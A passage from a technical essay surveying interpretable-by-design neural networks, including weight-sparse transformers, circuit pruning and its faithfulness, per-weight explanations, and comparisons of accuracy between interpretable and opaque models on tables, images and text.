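They found some evidence for this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples and found that the neuron's weak activations included many more unrelated words after the normalisation step than before it. The check was informal and the person sorting knew the hypothesis, but the result supports their worry that SoLU hides some features from anyone who looks only at its output. They also lost confidence in their measure of interpretability because it covers only a neuron's strongest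 activations.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues restrict the connections directly. Their models resemble GPT-2, mostly have eight layers, and learn from Python code that larger OpenAI models wrote. Each training step has two parts:

1. Gradient descent updates every weight as usual.
2. In each weight matrix, the program keeps the weights that are furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero.

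A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it larger than one of the nonzero weights. The share of nonzero weights starts at 100% and falls gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The program is also designed to leave every neuron at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons become permanently inactive. It allows only about a quarter of activations to be nonzero.

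Gao and colleagues left one part of the model dense, a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token according to the current one. Its meaning is easy to state, and with it the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing Python code. In one, it uses a file name to choose whether to open the file for reading or writing. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

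For each task, they then pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A circuit consists of nodes and the edges between them. A node can be a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry in the stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They used gradient descent to learn an on/off switch for every node, with a penalty for each node that stayed on. Switching a node off fixed it at its average activation over the training text.

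On average, circuits from a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model that predicted Python equally well. Ablating a sparse model's circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening it without adding nonzero weights improved both circuit size and predictions, perhaps because there were more possible places for the same number of connections.

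### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string has to end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and two neurons in the first MLP layer do most of the interesting work:

- Neuron 985 detects quotes. It is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind.
- Neuron 460 detects the type of quote. It is positive on a double quotation mark and negative on a single one.

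An attention head in layer 10 then copies the type of quote to the end of the string. Attention heads score each token by multiplying the token's "key" by a "query" from the current position. Softmax turns the scores into shares of attention, and the head adds up the tokens' "values", weighted by these shares. In this head, the key comes from neuron 985 and the value from neuron 460, while the query is nearly constant.

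Suppose the model has read print("hello and has to close the string. The bracket and the quotation mark form one token. With invented numbers and a query of 1, the head calculates:

| Token | Key | Share of attention | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Bracket and double quote | 4 | 96% | 3 | 2.9 |
| hello | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

The total of 2.9 is positive, which raises the score for a closing double quote. If the string had opened with a single quote, the value would be −3 and the total −2.9, which favours a closing single quote.

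This comes close to a full explanation of two neurons, because it covers what makes them fire, how the weights produce the firing, and what the firing changes. However, it is complete only for this task. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine. The other 32 could give the same neurons other functions, and Gao and colleagues found that only some of the circuit's nodes kept a single meaning across the whole training text. One that did was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings, and close to zero everywhere else.

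The researchers also checked whether they could treat the query as a constant. Fixing it at one value throughout the training text raised the loss about 18% as much as removing it did, so the approximation is good but not exact.

The researchers analysed three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, including the time to delete leftover nodes. They chose circuits that looked simple, so the other 17 may be harder to understand.

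### A failure the circuit predicted

Another task is to close a list with "]" if it is flat or "]]" if it is nested inside another list. The circuit has three steps:

1. It detects opening brackets.
2. An attention head with almost no preference between tokens averages this signal over everything so far. The average serves as a measure of nesting depth.
3. A second head checks whether the average is high enough for "]]".

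An average is an odd way to count, because it falls as the text gets longer. Suppose each opening bracket gives a signal of 1, every other token gives 0, and the second head's threshold is 0.25:

| List so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, short | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | ] |
| Nested, short | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | ]] |
| Nested, long | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ], which is wrong |

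Gao and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that long nested lists would make the model fail. The full model made the mistake as well as the pruned circuit, and its errors closely followed the strength of the depth signal. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The researchers also correctly predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat list with "]]".

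These predictions are better evidence than a high score on the original task because they concern inputs that were not used to find the circuit. But the circuit is more complicated than the three-step description. Its six channels have 283 edges connecting them to the rest of the network. The description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges.

The explanation for the set-or-string task is only partial. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it as a set or a string. When the name appears again later, another head uses the copied name to find that place and retrieve the type.

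### Circuits the model may not use

A pruned circuit can be small, readable and accurate without describing what the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer weight-sparse models on simple English stories and pruned them in nearly the same way. The sparse models had clearly smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, but on a third only some of them did, and by less. Drori then found four reasons to distrust the circuits:

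- **They can solve a nonsense task.** After "when leo went to the woods", the pruned model had to continue with "is", and after the same words about Rita, with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten.
- **They can leave out an essential step.** In the full model, one attention head concentrates on the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token and gets away with it because the remaining nodes are nearly silent except on names.
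- **Nodes can change their meaning.** One node was negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model.
- **They can generalise differently.** In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. The pruning examples always paired a male and a female name, so "the opposite of the second name" worked equally well. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs found only this wrong rule, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences.

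Pruning can evidently create a new mechanism as well as find an existing one, and rescaling inside the model makes creating one easier. With most nodes off, the activations are smaller, and the last normalisation step enlarges whatever remains. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger but didn't reliably generalise better.

The criticism may apply less strongly to OpenAI's circuits, which replace discarded nodes with their average values. Drori set discarded nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, but acknowledges that using averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the choice between "he" and "she" needed about 100 nodes. Still, Gao and colleagues report that their circuits do much worse when the discarded nodes take random values from real text instead.

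The successful predictions about brackets suggest that at least this circuit captures something the full model does. For other circuits, a commenter on Drori's post proposes a stricter test in which an adversary switches back on whichever combination of discarded nodes does the most damage. A circuit that works only because particular nodes are switched off should fail this test. Drori blames the pruning method for these problems and leaves open whether weight-sparse training itself is promising.

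### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying the full model one weight at a time. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single MLP weight to zero and record which next-token predictions change. They give the passages with the largest changes to a language model, which generates up to 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters. Each description is a short piece of Python code that returns true or false for any token, for example by checking whether the token is "import" or "from".

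Two scores measure how well a description fits:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the description is true − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off − normal loss)

inverse = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the description is false − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off − normal loss)

A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose the losses are:

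| Where the weight is on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2.3400 |
| Nowhere | 2.3410 |
| Only where the description is true | 2.3401 |
| Only where the description is false | 2.3408 |

The recovery is 1 − 0.0001/0.0010 = 0.9, and the inverse is 1 − 0.0008/0.0010 = 0.2. The overall score is the lower of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, so here it is 0.8. A weight passes if its best description scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. Without the second condition, a description that was always true would pass with a perfect score.

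Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the test to one of OpenAI's sparse models, to a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained with the same architecture, and to Pythia-70m, a small dense model. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
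| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The scores in the first column are high because the same text was used to choose the best of 100 descriptions and to score it, so some of the winners were lucky. The second column uses new text, but only one sample. A random description that is true for half of all tokens scores about 0.5, so a mediocre description can reach 0.75 on a favourable sample. Luck matters most for weights with tiny effects, because both scores involve dividing by the effect. When the effect is close to zero, measurement noise can produce almost any score.

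To count as robust, a weight had to average at least 0.75 over ten further samples and score reliably higher than an uninterpretable one. In Pythia, about half of the variation in scores between weights came from the choice of sample, compared with 10% to 15% in the sparse models. That is why almost none of the dense models' passes remain in the last column. But more than half of the OpenAI model's passes also fail this test, so 15% is a better figure to quote than the abstract's more generous "12 to 31%".

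Drori's two models are the fairest to compare, and the sparse one had over six times as many robustly explained weights as the other. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions shifted the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but never changed the ranking of the four models.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most of a sparse model's parameters are explained if the zeros are counted, since a weight of zero does nothing. This is true but not very informative. If 99% of a model's million weights are zero, explaining 15% of the rest would bring the total to 99.15% but leave 8,500 nonzero weights unexplained.

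A neuron's weights also show details that its label leaves out. One neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six raise its activation on speech verbs, three lower it on words such as "thought" and "believed", and others respond to commas and full stops. The neuron's activation is the net result of these effects, which nobody could separate by looking only at the passages that activate it. Some of the 20 weights failed the test individually, so parts of this account are tentative.

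The method explains when a weight matters but not what it computes. It may also miss weights that have a clear purpose, because short Python tests can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Scores can also depend heavily on which tests are allowed. For one weight involved in closing strings, the best description that used only the current token scored −0.98, while the best one that could also use up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83.

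### The price of zeros

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than a dense model of the same ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so it is hard to save work by skipping weights of zero when the nonzero weights are scattered irregularly. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in its units for dense matrices, compared with about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Training also requires calculating an update for every weight, including those at zero, and it leaves many neurons dead.

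Better software and training methods could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues think that such models can never be as efficient as dense ones, even on specialised hardware, and are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. A more modest hope is to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns in their circuits that also occur in larger dense models.

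Size is a second obstacle. The researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, which is a bad sign for scaling the method up. In the harder tasks, concepts were also still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, although much less than in dense models. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

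### Bridges to dense models

Because dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

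Besides predicting text, the sparse model and the bridges are trained so that the converted activations are close to the real ones and the two models work when joined together. For example, the dense model runs the first three layers, a bridge converts the result, and the sparse model runs the rest. The output should match what the dense model would have produced alone. Training also covers joins in the other direction, but each run switches between the models at most once.

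A change to one understandable node in the sparse model then corresponds to a change in the dense model. In one experiment, the researchers found a channel that records the type of quotation mark. They calculated how its activation differs between single and double quotes, passed the difference through the bridge, and added the result to the dense model's activations as it processed a double-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, which made a line beginning with "return" look like one beginning with "while", also raised the probability of a colon, but by less.

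This is evidence that the dense model represents the type of quote in a form the bridge can access. It is only weak evidence that the dense model uses the same circuit, because the bridge could map one node onto many dense neurons that compute the type of quote differently. The experiments covered only two tasks, hand-picked channels and a dense model with four layers. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges on a narrow range of text that matters for safety, such as cases of deception, because covering everything a frontier model does would take too many resources.

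### Looking for sparse connections after training

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a finished dense model and avoid training a sparse one from scratch. They replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A·B

Each column of A and the matching row of B define a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers choose A and B so that the product AB behaves like W on typical activations. They can then ablate the units as they would neurons.

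Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. Small errors built up across the layers and left the loss at 3.90, but adjusting the nonzero values reduced it to 3.44. A model trained sparsely from scratch, with the same number of nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45. The decomposition needed about 21 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the model trained from scratch. Ablating the decomposed model's circuits hurt performance on all four test tasks, while ablating the other model's circuits did almost no harm or even helped on two of them.

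This is a large saving, but the comparison is with a fairly mild form of sparsity. Only about 68% of the weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models. The largest model Yan and colleagues tried was Qwen3.5-27B, in which they replaced a single matrix. The new units also aren't the model's own neurons, and the researchers warn against assuming that each has one meaning.

Other designs limit attention or the number of active neurons. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) further trains existing models so that each token attends to few others. *Sparse Transformer* keeps all its weights but lets only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer fire at once. Its neurons were much easier to label than those of dense models. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons preserved at least 95% of the probability of the model's answer.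 The median circuit had 12 neurons. When the researchers trained a smaller dense MLP layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons.

Limiting how many neurons fire may also reduce performance less than removing weights does. In these models, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required a layer only about 2.3 times wider to keep the same loss. But the models have five layers and were trained only on short children's stories. Their neurons also still have all their connections, so tracing how the weights make one of them fire is as laborious as in an ordinary transformer.

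## Comparing performance with opaque networks

Researchers often report that an explainable design performs as well as an opaque one, but whether this is true can depend on what the comparison holds equal. For example, a weight-sparse transformer can do as well as a dense one if it uses far more compute.

### What to hold equal

Suppose two teams train networks to recognise plants, one explainable and one opaque, with these invented results:

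| Network | Parameters | Training time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable | 10 million | 40 hours | 5% |
| Opaque, same size | 10 million | 10 hours | 5% |
| Opaque, same training time | 40 million | 40 hours | 3% |

The explainable and opaque networks perform equally well at the same size, but the opaque one performs better with the same compute because its team can use the remaining 30 hours to train a network four times larger. A company that wants to run the network on a phone will care most about size, while one that trains a new network every week will care more about compute. The best measure of size is the number of parameters a network uses on a given input, since weights held at zero don't affect its output.

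The two networks should also be trained on the same examples, given the same test and tuned equally (tuning means trying out settings such as the size of the training steps). A team that tries 200 settings for its own design and one for the rival will probably get the better result even if its design is no better. This kind of bias can favor either the opaque network or the explainable one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, asks whether it is fair to compare CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

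Models should also be compared at an equal degree of explanation, which researchers check less often. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) discusses hybrid models, in which a simple model answers the easy inputs and passes the hard ones to a black box. Suppose a small tree is right on 98% of the easy half of the inputs and 70% of the hard half, while a black box is right on 98% and 90%. The tree alone scores 84%. The hybrid scores 94%, the same as the black box, but only half of its answers come with an explanation. Passing on more inputs makes a hybrid more accurate and less interpretable, so its accuracy means little without the share of inputs that the simple model handles.

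Even a model that people can read in full may not give a good reason for each answer. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations read directly off interpretable models can contain many redundant conditions. For example, a decision tree might diagnose flu from "fever, cough, over 60" even though it would give every patient with a fever the same answer. The paper recommends computing the shorter reason, which a program can do very quickly for trees.

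### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her main claim is about tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. According to Rudin, three if-then rules about age and past crimes are just as accurate. She also cites a 2018 credit-scoring competition in which interpretable models did as well as black boxes, although the organisers had asked for a black box with explanations attached.

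Rudin also objects to testing models on a fixed dataset. When her team predicted electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. But reading the simpler models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. Giving every model the same data, as recommended above, leaves out this benefit, which is a good reason to run a second comparison in which each team can clean the data as it likes. However, people can also find errors without an interpretable model.

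Rudin explains these results with the "Rashomon set", the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains how noise enlarges the set. When outcomes depend partly on chance, complex models fit the chance part and do worse on new cases. The analyst then has to choose from simpler models, and a larger share of these are about equally good. Simple functions can also approximate many complex ones, so some of the good models will be simpler still.

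If the best possible model predicts rearrest correctly 70% of the time, luck typically moves its score on 1,000 test cases by about 1.4 percentage points, so a simple model that scores 69% could easily be as good. If the best possible model is right 99% of the time, luck moves its score by only about 0.3 points, so a simple model that scores 98% is probably worse.

The argument makes an accurate, interpretable model likely, not certain, and doesn't make it easy to find. One approach is to search for the model that minimises

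share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it prevents errors on at least 1% of the examples. There are too many possible rule lists to try them all. Rudin's group could solve one such problem in under a minute, but only after proving theorems that rule out most of the candidates. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that a method for optimal sparse trees took up to 100 times longer than ordinary tree-building.

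Rudin doesn't extend the argument to images and text. She calls those problems "non-noisy", since whether a photograph contains a chair isn't a matter of chance, and she accepts that very complex networks dominate them. This is a large concession for anyone interested in neurons, because most of the networks people want to explain work on images or text.

But noise alone can't explain the size of the trade-off. The next word in a sentence is often unpredictable, yet large language models predict it far better than simple models do. This is plausibly because they learn from so much text that the noise averages out, leaving a lot of real structure for a complex model to find. If so, the size of the trade-off also depends on how much structure the task has and how much data there is.

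### What the critics dispute

Some critics make roughly the same distinction as Rudin herself. *Transparent AI* (2025) expects little or no performance gap where relationships are simple or well understood, and possibly a larger one for data with many dimensions or subtle patterns. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* goes further, arguing that intrinsically explainable algorithms can't adequately model many interesting real problems.

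*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that experts may be able to build an interpretable model that matches a black box, but only by putting a lot of their own knowledge into it. This labour is another quantity that a comparison should hold equal. Two models could have the same test accuracy even though the interpretable one took a physicist six months to build and the black box took a student a week.

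Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post hoc explanation in medicine, dispute that doctors need interpretable models. Doctors already rely on colleagues whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached their judgement. A doctor can also justify trusting a black box by its record, training data and known weaknesses. In the lung study Hatherley and colleagues cite, radiologists with saliency maps were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

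These are reasonable arguments for allowing black boxes, but they don't show that interpretable models perform worse. If an interpretable model were equally accurate and needed no more resources, there would be little reason to prefer the black box. The performance gap has to be measured in experiments, and it differs a lot by type of data.

### Tables

An additive model gives each column of a table its own contribution and adds them up:

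score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a curve that turns one variable, such as a patient's age, into points for or against an outcome. In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues made each curve a small neural network with a single input and trained all the networks together by gradient descent. Nobody needs to label the neurons inside them, because a plot of each curve shows everything its network does, and the full set of plots describes the model exactly.

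Agarwal and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary deep network, plain regression, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Higher scores are better for the first two tasks below. The figures for the last two are errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Neural additive model | Deep network | XGBoost | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.844 | 0.791 |
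| Financial fraud | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.975 |
| House prices in California | 0.562 | 0.492 | 0.532 | 0.728 |
| Credit scores | 3.490 | 3.324 | 3.345 | 4.344 |

On the first two tasks, the differences between the additive model and the deep network are too small to matter. On house prices, the additive model's error is 14% higher. A likely reason is that location depends on longitude and latitude together. The town of Redding has almost the same longitude as San Francisco but is about 200 miles farther north. An additive model has to give houses in both places the same number of points for their longitude.

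One remedy is to add a function for each pair of variables, which people can view as a heat map. But 100 variables have 4,950 pairs, and 500 have 124,750. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* that the plain pairwise versions couldn't run on more than about 100 variables, even with 80 gigabytes of memory. Their version learns during training which variables and pairs to keep, for example 50 of each. On datasets with 500 to 5,000 variables, it performed as well as or better than other additive models. One of those datasets consists of small pictures of clothing, where each variable is a pixel, and a reader would learn almost nothing from the curve for a single pixel, even though the curve would be exact.

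Other comparisons on tabular data also show small gaps. In *InterpretML* (2019), an additive model built from decision trees scored at least as well as XGBoost on four of five datasets, though it took somewhat longer to train. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, and describes the difference as a real loss in performance. It also found that predictions reconstructed from explanations of the black box were almost as accurate as the black box's own. This supports using post hoc explanations in practice, although a reconstruction can predict well without following the same steps as the black box.

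XNNTab (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) keeps the hidden layers of an ordinary network. A sparse autoencoder turns the last hidden layer's activations into features, and a linear layer predicts the answer from these features alone. A program then looks for a short rule describing the table rows that strongly activate each feature. In census data on income, one rule is "not married, aged 37 or under, and below a certain level of education".

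Averaged over seven datasets, the F1 scores were 0.81 for XNNTab, 0.81 for an ordinary network, 0.83 for XGBoost and 0.76 for single decision trees. XNNTab trailed XGBoost most on predicting types of forest, where it scored 0.88 and XGBoost 0.94. Elhadri and colleagues also compare XNNTab with more recent deep networks, but they took those networks' scores from papers that split the data differently, so small differences in score mean little.

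The accuracy is good, but the explanations are much weaker than an additive model's. On the forest data, an average of 115 features are active for each decision, and each rule has about two conditions, so a reader would have to check roughly 250 conditions to follow one answer. The rules are also post hoc labels, with the same weakness as the "dog" label. One rule describes women aged 18 or under who work fewer than 25 hours a week, but it matches only 24% of the people who strongly activate its feature. The linear layer uses the activations, not the rules, so a stricter test would replace each activation with a yes or no from its rule and measure how much accuracy survives.

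### Images

Prototype networks classify a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, introduced the best-known version in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It works as follows:

1. Ordinary convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid, with a list of numbers for each patch.
2. Each class has several prototypes, which are lists of the same kind. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest list from a real photograph of that class, so people can look at the matching patch.
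3. For a new photograph, the network finds the patch that comes closest to each prototype and turns the distance into a similarity score.
4. A weighted sum of the similarity scores gives the score for each class.

In a made-up example where every weight is 1, a bird might score 4 for its likeness to a clay-coloured sparrow's head, 3 for the throat and 2 for the feathers. The sparrow's total of 9 is higher than a rival species' total of 6.

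Rudin reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the networks they came from. In tests on 200 bird species, they lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, and combining several of them recovered some of the loss. The loss is modest, but the convolutional layers that determine what counts as similar remain as opaque as before.

People tend to misjudge that similarity, even though the prototypes are part of the network's calculation. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that even JPEG compression, which people barely notice, can change which prototypes a photograph matches. A reader who sees two similar heads assumes that the network compared the heads, when it may have responded to something invisible. *HIVE* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested prototype networks and other methods on people. Participants often disagreed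 with the networks about which patches were alike. Explanations also led people to trust wrong predictions, and didn't help them enough in telling right predictions from wrong ones.

B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in *B-cos Networks* (2022), change the neuron itself. An ordinary neuron computes w·x, which is the length of x times the length of w times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos neuron fixes the length of w at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B:

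output = |x| × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ × (sign of the cosine)

With B = 2, an input that points in the same direction as the weights keeps its full strength. An input whose cosine with the weights is 0.5 is reduced to a quarter of its strength, whereas an ordinary neuron with weights of length 1 would reduce it to half. The neuron can therefore produce a strong output only if training aligns its weights with patterns that occur in the images.

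For each photograph, all the layers of a B-cos network together amount to a single multiplication, so a program can calculate exactly how much each pixel contributed to the answer or to a hidden neuron. The contributions form a picture in which people can often recognise the object. On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the accuracy of B-cos versions of common networks came within about two percentage points of the originals.

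This is impressive given that every neuron was changed. But the multiplication is different for each photograph, so it explains only one firing at a time. To learn what a neuron responds to in general, someone still has to look at many examples and find a description, with the same risks as for an ordinary neuron.

### Starting from a known algorithm

Designers can also start from an algorithm that people already understand and let training change it only a little. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) did this for textures such as fabric or gravel in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*. They started from the scattering transform, which filters an image with wavelets (small ripple patterns, each with its own width and angle), discards the sign of the result and averages over space. Before training, every filter has a known purpose, such as detecting fine diagonal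 stripes.

Ordinary training could move the filters anywhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for leaving the starting point:

total loss = classification loss + λ × (distance from the starting weights)²

A proven bound limits how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images. The main part of the bound is proportional to R/√M, where R is the distance the weights may move and M is the number of training images. If the weights may move twice as far, the network needs four times as many training images for the same guarantee, so limiting how far they move should help most when data is scarce.

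The experiments support this. With only 0.5% of the satellite images for training, the fine-tuned network was right 65% of the time, compared with 45% for the same network trained from a random start and 28% for the unmodified algorithm. With all the training data, its lead over the randomly started network shrank to 2.5 percentage points (94.5% against 92.0%).

The results were worse on MINC-2500, a set of photographs of materials that look less like pure textures. With all the data, the network reached 57.2%. Another scattering design, which keeps the wavelets fixed but adds freely learned layers, reached 69.6%. The extra layers have no known purpose, so part of the 12-point gap comes from keeping the network understandable.

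Changing λ measures that price more directly, because the architecture and data stay the same:

| Penalty for moving (λ) | Materials | Satellite images | Described textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.2% | 94.5% | 43.3% |
| 0.1 | 53.3% | 93.2% | 42.3% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 92.0% | 40.8% |

With the full training sets, keeping the network closer to the algorithm lowered accuracy every time. The filters stayed roughly wavelet-like even without the penalty, but with λ = 1 their widths and angles hardly changed. The comparison is one of the fairest available because it varies little besides the degree of explanation. It would be more useful if it included a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs as another baseline, because most people with a small dataset would use one.

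### A claimed match for language models

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". They state in the abstract that their language models match the performance of equivalent opaque ones without compromising interpretability.

In one theory, a model is interpretable if it meets three conditions. The model and its user must agree on what each concept means, the prediction must depend only on the concepts, and the model must combine them in a way simple enough for the user to follow. The theory also explains why meeting these conditions should reduce accuracy. Concepts come from the input, so they can't contain more information about the next word than the input does, and a short list of concepts usually contains less.

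To recover what is missing, the researchers add a residual to the score from the concepts, much as Steerling-8B does. They train the concept part as if it were alone, and the residual learns to correct its mistakes without changing it. This prevents a common failure in which the residual learns the task faster than the concept part and the concepts contribute very little. A user can switch the residual off to get back the purely concept-based model.

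The test was tiny. The models have four layers, use a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens and 623 concepts, and were trained on simple children's stories for 5,000 steps, or about 82 million tokens. The opaque model has 4.21 million parameters, and the best interpretable one has 6.02 million, which is 43% more.

Their performance isn't equal either. Using only concepts, the perplexity is more than ten times that of the opaque model, roughly as if the model had to choose among ten times as many equally likely tokens. According to the paper's results section, a residual closes "most of this gap", a weaker claim than the abstract's. Since the concepts do so badly on their own, much of the full model's accuracy must come from the residual. But the residual is a route from input to prediction that bypasses the concepts, which the researchers' second condition rules out, so only the much less accurate concepts-only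 version fully meets their conditions.

Barbiero and colleagues can fairly reply that the concepts keep their influence. Changing a concept had the same effect whether the residual was on or off, and about twice the effect it had in a model with an unrestricted residual. That is useful for someone who wants to steer a model. It supports the more modest conclusion that designers can add an understandable part to a small language model without losing much accuracy, but it doesn't show that people can understand the rest of the model.

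They also examined Steerling-8B, which they call the largest concept-based model available, and found that about 500 of its named concepts accounted for nearly all of the prediction's dependence on the input. When they kept only 16 concepts active, few enough for a person to read, the model's predictions got worse.

### The designs side by side

The table includes three designs from earlier sections. The gaps are not directly comparable, because the designs explain very different amounts.

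| Design | Task | Scale | Gap to an opaque counterpart | What people can explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | Four tables | One small network per variable | None on two tasks, 5% and 14% more error on the others | The whole calculation |
| XNNTab | Seven tables | 1,000 to 581,012 rows | None to an ordinary network, 0.02 in F1 to XGBoost | Part of what each final feature responds to |
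| Essence network | MNIST | 394 pairwise neurons | 1.1 points, or none in a much larger version | Which two clusters each neuron separates |
| Prototype network | 200 bird species | About 12,000 photographs | Up to 3.5 points | Which training patches the image matched |
| B-cos network | ImageNet | Over a million photographs | Up to about two points | Each pixel's contribution, one image at a time |
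| Fine-tuned scattering network | Four image sets | Small convolutional networks | None to a random start, 12 points to a freer design on materials | Roughly what each filter detects |
| Concepts with an isolated residual | Children's stories | 6 million parameters | Somewhat higher perplexity, with 43% more parameters | The effect of 623 concepts |
| Steerling-8B | General text | 8 billion parameters | Unknown at full size | Each concept's share of the output score |
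| Weight-sparse transformer | Python code | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times more compute | Circuits for a few small tasks |

Most of the designs that perform nearly as well as opaque networks explain only the last step, or one answer at a time, and leave the layers underneath opaque. Weight-sparse transformers make the connections inside the network easier to understand, but they need far more compute to match an opaque network's performance. Neural additive models explain the whole model with a small loss in performance, but only because people have already named every input.

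None of these models is close to the frontier. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations to train. In 2024, Meta used 500 times as many, 3.8 × 10²⁵, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, and the leading models at the end of 2026 are much more capable than that. If Gao and colleagues' estimate held at that scale, a weight-sparse transformer as good as the Llama model would need between 4 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁸ operations to train.

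### An inherent cost, or too little investment?

Developers have put far more effort into opaque networks than into explainable ones, so part of any performance gap may reflect that effort rather than the design. Rudin notes that prototype networks lack the training tricks that researchers have worked out for ordinary networks. Small changes can still bring large gains. Kishimoto and colleagues made neural additive layers two to six times faster, largely by choosing a different standard function for multiplying matrices.

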